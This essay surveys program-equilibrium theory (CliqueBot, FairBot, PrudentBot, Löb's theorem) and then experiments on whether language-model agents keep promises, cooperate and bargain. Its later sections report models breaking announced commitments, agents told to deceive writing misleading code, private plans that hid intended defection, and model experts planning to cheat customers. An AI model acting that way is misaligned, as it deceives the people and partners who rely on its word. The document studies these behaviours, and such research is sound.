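People are too bad at judging strangers for honest trustees to rely on being recognised as honest. An agent whose disposition is written down in full is at the opposite extreme. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program to play for her. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the players collect the usual 6, 4, 2 or 0. Players can't intervene after submitting, so a program both shows what its author will do and binds her to it.

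Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one while the other's stays the same. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the underlying idea to a 1956 essay in which Schelling advised a player to commit himself to "a conditional choice".

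### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program, which researchers now call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can refer to its own code through a standard programming trick called quining.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 4 each. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although it is not an equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

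CliqueBot also solves the problem that undermined the secret handshake. A mimic could give the handshake and then defect, but CliqueBot cooperates only if the code its opponent will run matches its own. Any edit that made a copy defect against CliqueBot would also stop it from matching.

The drawback is that harmless edits also cause defection. If two people write CliqueBot separately and name a variable differently, their programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to work out beforehand which ones to include.

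### Cooperating only on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could judge an unfamiliar opponent. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can do this because statements about what a program does can be translated into statements about whole numbers, which FairBot tries to prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length.

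FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates too, so no program can exploit it as long as its axioms prove only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and whether the other cooperates depends on what it can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore both look consistent.

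1. Suppose X has a proof. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and X is true.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so the axioms are enough to prove it. They prove "if X has a proof, then X is true".
3. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any statement for which the axioms prove this. It says that the axioms then also prove the statement itself. So X has a proof.
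4. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", they also prove X. The axioms can't prove that premise for every statement, however obvious it seems, because they can't establish their own reliability. The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then X is true". Suppose S has a proof. The axioms then prove that if S has a proof, X is true. They can also verify that S has a proof, so they prove X. By the premise, X is true. So if S has a proof, X is true, which is S itself. We have therefore proved S, and X follows.

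FairBot avoids an endless regress because it never runs the other program. It searches for a proof, and the one that Löb's theorem supplies is finite. A version of the theorem also covers programs that stop searching at a certain proof length, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different axioms.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect only because each looks for a proof of cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other when their search limits are high enough, even though CUPOD's rule seems friendlier than FairBot's. The four steps work equally well when X is "both CUPODs defect".

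Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for one set of axioms that treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Swapping the two words turns either proof into the other without changing its length, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it would cooperate. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and gets 6, while CUPOD, the more trusting program, cooperates and gets 0.

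### Whether to spare the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot adds a second check. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The table shows what each row's program earns against each column's.

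| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Always defects | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CliqueBot | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

PrudentBot's second check needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Proving that the search fails requires ruling out that the axioms "prove" something false, and Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that the original axioms are consistent when it makes the second check.

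PrudentBot protects cooperation in the long run by defecting against unconditional cooperators. In a population of FairBots, unconditional cooperators earn 4 like everyone else, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then earn 6 against them. Among PrudentBots, unconditional cooperators earn 0 and die out.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a joke about the common cold. A person with a cold could help the virus by infecting his friends, and the virus could harm him by mutating and putting him in hospital. He expects the virus to stay mild whatever he does, so it resembles an unconditional cooperator, but nobody would infect his friends to repay it. The example shows that not everything that behaves like a cooperator deserves cooperation in return, though it is less persuasive when the cooperator is a generous person.

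No program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write another that cooperates with every program but that one. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects, so it rewards the behaviour PrudentBot was designed to avoid.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also simulate the other program and copy its move. If both do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) fixed this by giving the program a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

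Suppose each program has a 5% chance of cooperating without looking at its opponent. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates without looking, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so they all cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so it averages 2.20 instead of the 4 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium until the chance of not looking exceeds one half.

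Simulating the other player's program, with a small chance of skipping the simulation, takes much less computation than searching for proofs, but it doesn't extend easily to larger groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that with three players, each program that doesn't skip must simulate two others. If the chance of skipping is 5%, every simulation sets off 1.9 more on average, so they multiply instead of dying out.

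### When programs learn only part of the truth

All of these programs have full access to the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only some information about their opponent, through a signal that gives the probability that it is each of eight known programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and the two that always do the same thing. The program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with, then cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be one of them. They call the required probability the program's caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates when it is at least 80% sure that it faces a program it would cooperate with.

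Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. One kind of signal made programs look alike if they behaved alike, and the other if their code was similar. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. They found the equilibria and also simulated selection.

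With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In one, the players always cooperated, and in another they always defected. In the third, they played a mixture in which both cooperated 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DUPOC at least one time in nine, and no other program appeared in all of them. Every simulated population ended up cooperating. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it shared the population with other cooperative programs, including the one that always cooperates.

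Cooperation disappeared suddenly as transparency fell. With behaviour-based signals and a caution of 0.8, every simulated population reached a fully cooperative equilibrium at a transparency of 0.48, but at 0.47 all equilibria were fully defecting. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 with behaviour-based signals and 0.07 with code-based signals. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended up defecting, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

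This looks much more encouraging than Heller and Mohlin's result that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable if there is any chance that agents of the same level fail to read each other. The difference probably comes from the newcomers each model allows. Heller and Mohlin allowed agents with any preferences, and some of these can always exploit a cooperator's tolerance. Duclaux and colleagues allowed only eight programs, none of them written to fool the signal. Signals based on code would be especially easy to fool, since changing one word can turn a cooperative program into a defecting one.

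A theorem in the same paper shows why such mimics matter. If each player can always swap her program for one that looks the same to the other player but does whatever she likes, then program equilibria in which players don't randomise produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect, even if they can see each other's programs in great detail.

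The exact thresholds also depend on the choice of eight programs and on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. When Duclaux and colleagues made the opposite assumption about those proofs, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency. High transparency still supported cooperation under partial information, but no longer with a single threshold.

### Language models as readers and writers

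Proof-based cooperation has so far been mostly theoretical, because arbitrary programs are very hard to analyse. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, the submitted programs could read each other's code, but analysis worked so badly that the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can read code much as a human programmer does, so researchers have tried them in such games.

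Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand what a strategy will do. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0% when they removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and still 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

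This task is easier than FairBot's because the partner in the test always cooperates, so the model never has to reason about a program that is reasoning about it. An error rate of 12% would also matter a great deal if people wrote programs to mislead the reader, which the people who wrote these strategies had no reason to do.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches, and each copy could rewrite its program after seeing its opponent's previous code and the results. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. Each player gains a point for taking a coin of her own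 colour and loses two when the other player takes one.

The deceptive agents did not earn much more than the agents they faced, even though they often tried to exploit them and were the only type that regularly wrote code meant to mislead. Every type earned most when paired with the cooperative agents, who lost only a moderate amount to the others.

When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection using these payoffs, the long-run outcome depended on the game. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so which type took over depended on the starting mixture.

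The experiment is weak evidence that visible code sustained cooperation. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents could adapt to what they had already seen. Matches also lasted ten rounds, and simple reciprocal strategies do well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even when players can't read each other's code.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, removes repetition and replaces the programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. The recipient has no move, but the dictator's choice may depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass wrote nine strategies and matched each with all nine, including itself, in both roles. He scored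 payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so the first 30 units are worth about five times as much as the next 30.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Strategies that share with it, out of 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with you | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who are too generous to defectors | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 7 | 57.7 |
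| Generous | Always share | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 1 | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Two different models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 cases, so the result doesn't depend much on which judge reads the documents.

Mirror is FairBot written in English, and it has the same circularity. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule. No theorem settles the outcome here, and the model acting as judge ruled that they share. Glass attributes this result to the judge and not to the strategy, so another judge could rule that two Mirrors take.

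The results also depend on payoffs that let a strategy share at little loss to itself. A strategy can share with five others without a net loss for each additional one that it persuades to share with it. Glass found that conditional cooperation did best whenever a half share was worth more than half as much as the whole. When it was worth less, sharing reduced the total value and Selfish took over.

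### What is left of the moral disposition

A trustee who cares only about money can now do as well as one with a conscience. She submits a program that returns 4 euros whenever the trustor's program hands over its 3 on the condition that hers returns the 4. The trustor can read her program, so he submits one that hands the money over, and she ends up with 2 instead of 0. She needs no guilt or fixed character, because the program commits her to returning the money, as a *g* of 4 did before. She makes her calculation earlier, when she chooses the program.

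A trustee who chooses her program for profit acts differently from one with a conscience when binding herself gains her nothing. If the trustor's program gives money to everyone, the profit-seeking trustee keeps all 6 euros, as McClennen's resolute chooser would. She also keeps them if nobody can read her program, while a trustee with a conscience still returns the money. Because she commits only as far as the situation rewards, programs chosen for profit will tend to resemble PrudentBot.

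Peter Danielson had already asked in *Artificial Morality* (1992) whether such an agent counts as moral. He built simple artificial players and ran tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which his moral players did better than amoral ones. Like Gauthier and McClennen, he thought moral constraint can be rational. Gauthier argued mainly from principle, while Danielson wanted agents to communicate, test one another's principles and copy the ones that worked.

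Danielson distinguished two kinds of conditional strategy. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, as FairBot does. A reciprocal cooperator does so only if its own cooperation is needed to secure the other's. It therefore cooperates with conditional cooperators but exploits unconditional ones, as PrudentBot does, and so earns more than a conditional cooperator. Danielson then discussed whether such a strategy is moral in a chapter called "A Moral Monster?"

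The reciprocal cooperator is arguably moral. When it meets another of its kind it accepts 4, although it would get 6 if it could defect without changing what the other does. A calculating agent that chose afresh at that moment would never do this. But most people would also expect a moral agent to leave harmless people alone, and this one cheats those who would never cheat anybody, because it cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own.

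Glass's tournament suggests that the profit from such exploitation depends on which other strategies are present. Chivalry refuses to share with strategies that take from Generous. A dictator gains about 0.68 points by taking from Generous but loses 3.43 when Chivalry refuses to share with it, so the exploitation is profitable only if there are more than five Generous strategies for every Chivalry. The Cooperation coalition instead takes from Generous, because Generous's sharing helps defectors. Chivalry and the Cooperation coalition also take from each other, although both share with other cooperators and neither shares with Selfish.

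Which norm prevails depends on the starting population. Under strong selection, 79.6% of Glass's 2,000 random starting mixtures ended up with the coalition's norm and no Generous strategies. The other 20.4% ended up with Chivalry's norm, and Generous strategies survived. Nearly everybody cooperated in both outcomes, so selection for cooperation alone does not determine whether the generous get protection. Danielson (2002) makes a similar point about human preferences in *Competition among cooperators*, where he notes that many different reciprocal strategies can pass an evolutionary test.

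### Too many equilibria

When agents can read each other's code, cooperation becomes possible but not guaranteed. Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching to a different program. The same holds in Glass's game if everybody submits Selfish.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which says roughly that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is 2. Suppose two programs check each other's text, as CliqueBot does. If the texts are the expected ones, the first program cooperates 55% of the time and the second always cooperates, so the first player averages 4.90 and the second 2.20. Otherwise, both programs defect. The second player is getting a bad deal, but switching to any other program would leave her with 2 or less. Simulation-based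 programs can enforce only some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can, though mutual cooperation is among them.

Agents that can read each other's code still have to settle on an outcome. The prisoner's dilemma makes this problem look less serious than it is, because equal cooperation is an obvious target. There is no obvious target when players have to divide 10 euros and each has her own idea of a fair share. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without solving them. Both players must choose a program before seeing the other's, which recreates the race to commit, and they can still submit clashing demands even if their programs can read each other's code perfectly.

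*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* points out that most work on program games studies equilibria and says little about players who fail to reach the same one. Being able to predict an opponent can also make things worse. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues in which agents can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation helped when distrust was the only obstacle to cooperation, but in other games it left the agents worse off because it made new threats possible.

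## Whether today's language-model agents keep promises and refuse bad deals

Language models already negotiate and trade for their users, but nobody can read one the way FairBot reads a program to find out what it will do if somebody trusts it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so researchers study language models much as they study people, by describing a game to them and recording their choices. These experiments can show whether a model keeps its word, but not whether it feels anything like guilt when it doesn't.

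### Announcements that somebody else wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from six developers in six one-shot games. Each prompt gave the rules, the action the model had publicly announced and the other players' announcements, then asked what the model would actually do. The announcements were not binding, and the prompt told the model to maximise its payout. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

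This rate doesn't measure lying, because the models did not write the announcements. Shi and colleagues assigned the players every possible combination of announcements in turn. An agent that ignored its own announcement would therefore contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, which averages to two thirds if the games count equally. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements in 66.7% of scenarios, whether there were three, four or five players. The other models, apart from Qwen3-30B, were close to this, so the announcements seem to have had little influence on what most models did.

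Many of the departures harmed nobody. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. Suppose there are five players, and the model and three others have "announced" that they will go. If all four go, each loses 5 dollars. If the model stays home, it loses nothing and the others are no worse off. The models departed from an announcement 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only by harming the group.

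The 38.4% figure is more relevant to a trustor. It means the models kept their word at most about 62% of the time, and the trustor with 3 euros needs more than 75%. The comparison is loose because an assigned announcement is a weak kind of promise. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. That inference wouldn't be safe for people, since Vanberg's deciders kept their own promises much more often than promises somebody else had made.

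Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied broken announcements. For most models, more than half of these explanations barely acknowledged the contradiction or didn't mention it. But the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, so the omission is weak evidence that the models overlooked the contradiction.

### Announcements the models wrote themselves

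In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The table shows how often each model broke its word when all five agents ran on the same model.

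| Model | Game with fewest broken announcements | Game with most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0%, weakest link | 61.9%, volunteer's dilemma |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 15.3%, weakest link | 96.7%, diner's dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.2%, tragedy of the commons | 98.6%, the bar game |

The payoffs explain part of this range. In the weakest-link game, effort reduces a player's own payoff, and everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. If the others do what they announced, a player does best to match the lowest of them, so even a self-interested agent has reason to keep a sensible promise. Claude's perfect record of keeping promises over 1,000 choices in this game is therefore poor evidence of a conscience.

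The diner's dilemma, in which five friends split a restaurant bill equally, is a harder test. A cheap dish gives its eater 5 dollars' worth of pleasure and adds 2 dollars to the bill, while an expensive dish gives 10 and adds 8. If all five order the cheap dish, each comes out 3 dollars ahead, and if all order the expensive one, each comes out 2 dollars ahead. But anyone who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 dollars' worth of pleasure and pays only 1.20 more, so she is 3.80 better off whatever the others order.

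GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive dish every round and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their word about as often, 98.4% of the time, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99. Agents that often break their announcements may therefore be choosing either selfishly or cooperatively.

When an agent broke its announcement, its private plan usually showed beforehand that it would. This was true of over 90% of broken announcements in the combinations of model and game that had the most of them. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone suffers unless somebody accepts a small loss, it was true of only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements, so even a partner who could read its plans would usually have had no warning. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its choice. Their prompt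 also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Some agents became more honest with experience. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer's dilemma, where its rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth.

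Greater honesty did not always lead to cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. But they kept ordering the expensive dish, and each still earned 2. In the trust game, such an agent would be a trustee who honestly says she will keep the money.

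Llama did badly among the other models. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap persisted for all ten rounds, although Llama could see what the others had ordered each time.

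Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. In the diner's dilemma, an agent that believes others will order the cheap dish ends up paying part of the bill for those that order the expensive one. But Llama also ordered the cheap dish when other Llama agents had announced the expensive one, which doesn't fit this explanation well. It may simply be inclined to order cheaply. Either way, the loss depends on the game. The gaps were at most 0.45 in the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pool, and below 0.40 in three others.

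Some models break few promises but cooperate very little. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes groups whose members could each contribute up to 20 tokens to a common effort. The Grok model contributed 1.5 tokens on average when it could not communicate, but it rarely deceived anyone when it could communicate. A Qwen model contributed nothing on its own. It later made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3%, about ten times the rate of any other model. Its partners could not have expected it to cooperate in general, but they could have relied on most of its promises.

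An agent may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies an old idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform it, to agents whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. For example, an assistant that has no memory between conversations can't keep a promise to remember a customer's request next week. Guilt would not help, since the agent would be unable to keep its word even if it fully intended to.

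### Cooperation when it pays

If models do whatever their instructions reward, changing the rewards should change their behaviour. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game with simultaneous moves, and told each to maximise its own points. With nothing added to the games, the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, from 2024, was the exception and cooperated about half the time, but it too mostly kept its money in the public goods game.

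Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation profitable. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In another, players changed partners every round but could see each partner's record. Players could also hand their decision to a mediator with published rules, or sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what each did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

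In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both use it and defect for a player who uses it alone. Using it then never earns less than defecting. A contract could instead make anyone who defects against a cooperator pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating then earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 3 rather than 2 against a defector, so both players do best to cooperate.

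The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero means everyone defected, and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned more.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Record of the partner's past choices | 32% | not tested |
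| The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 23% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, though a record without the earlier partners' histories supports it only in a weaker sense. The models did best with contracts and mediators, which are outside commitment devices that let an agent cooperate without trusting anyone's character. In their written explanations, the models most often appealed to their own gain. Those that survived selection cooperated almost perfectly when they had one of these devices or repeated play, and hardly at all otherwise. GPT-4o was willing to cooperate even without them, which lost it points, and selection eliminated it. The theory of hidden preferences predicts this outcome for a conscience that nobody can detect.

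The models used records of past behaviour badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. A good reputation does seem to help in some settings, however. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one. The partner's actual strategy had a much larger effect, while the emotion the partner displayed had no detectable effect. Showing anger can win a better offer from a person, but it might not win one from these models.

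### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared such models with versions that answer directly. They ran each model 100 times in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a one-shot public goods game. The table shows how often each cooperated.

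| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

Reasoning models may differ from other models in more than their reasoning, since developers train them differently. Li and Shirado partly addressed this by making GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. People in the experiments described earlier trusted helpers less if the helpers had calculated before helping, and similar distrust would have been justified with most of these models.

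The loss grew when the models played together for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually stopped contributing too. A group with two of each model began with about 58% cooperation and ended below 50%.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later work suggests that reasoning is only part of the cause. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning on or off when no arrangement supported cooperation. They speculate that developers now use text from reasoning models to train even the models that answer directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's small drop in cooperation also shows that reasoning need not destroy it.

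Self-interest can't explain every refusal to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a setting in which agents lost nothing by helping each other, yet some models withheld help. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning. It seems to have carried over a habit from bargaining to a situation with nothing to bargain for. GPT-4.1-mini also did poorly but almost never wrote about withholding anything. It lacked the skill to do better, so a partner who judged it only by results could mistake incompetence for ill will.

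### Refusing bad offers

Li and Shirado also had their models play the ultimatum game as responders. On average, GPT-4o would accept as little as 10% of the money and o1 as little as 7%, well below the 20% that people usually hold out for. Reasoning did not always make models more compliant, since DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, held out for 22% on average, compared with 10% for V3.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested whether models' refusals depend on how many points they get for refusing. He used twelve small models that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card, and offered each a fixed series of amounts from 10 to 50 points out of 100. He ran the ordinary game and a version in which refusing gave the responder 40 points. In that version, a responder who wants points should refuse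 anything below 40 and accept anything above.

Only one of the twelve did this, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. It refused offers of up to 37 points in more than 95% of cases and accepted those of 40 or more. Two others moved their threshold part of the way towards 40, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

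Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing became worth 40 points, it refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than refusing would have. This threshold was close to the one researchers often report for people, a third of the money, and Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that the model had memorised that figure.

Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 refused nearly all offers in the ordinary game. Such a responder is firm, but gives the proposer no reason to raise his offer, because she will refuse the higher one too. The model that responded correctly to the 40 points behaved as a calculating agent would. Neither pattern resembles the stubborn responder who refuses 1 euro out of 4 but accepts 2.

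Refusals can also depend on what a model has just read. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models text meant to induce an emotion before offering them unfair splits of various sums. Most refused more often after text meant to induce sadness or disgust than after neutral text, as people do in some experiments. The models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of those experiments. Even so, a proposer who can send a model text before making an offer might change what the model will accept.

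Willingness to cooperate does not predict how hard a model bargains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had models play the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share of a sum at the same time and get nothing if their claims exceed the total. Across all the models, those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not claim less. Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41%. Claims that low succeed even against an opponent who claims 59%, but two agents who each claim 41% leave 18% of the money unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models claimed more than Anthropic's. They also offered less in the ultimatum game, where Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%.

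### Whether a partner could rely on them

Language-model agents have regular habits, but a partner couldn't safely rely on them outside the setting where he had observed them. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, four Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5% and 6.3%. The developer explained more of the variation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability, so knowing which company made an agent would help predict how often it cooperates, at least in that game.

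Claude models behaved differently in other games. Claude cooperated in every round in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, defected almost every time when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points, and ordered the expensive dish every round in a dining game with GPT-5.2. The Claude versions and the games also differed, so it is unclear exactly how much the instructions mattered. But the instruction to maximise points seems to have overridden whatever made Claude cooperate elsewhere, and a binding disposition should have withstood it.

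Small changes that should not matter can have large effects, at least on small models. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, and telling it to play a self-interested character eliminated its cooperation. In one test from *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80, while Gemma 3 cooperated 100% of the time however many rounds it saw.

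The newest models tested in these games, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, came out before the middle of 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. These may be steadier, especially if they were trained to have a consistent character. But the change from GPT-4o to its successors shows that a partner can't assume an updated model will behave like the one it replaces.

A partner also has to worry about instructions he can't see. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies markets in which an expert both diagnoses a customer's problem and sells the remedy, so the customer can't tell whether she needed what she bought. Language models playing the expert consistently planned to cheat. When experts weren't liable for bad results, language models playing the customers never completed a deal with them. The experts cheated less when their instructions included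 a concern for others.

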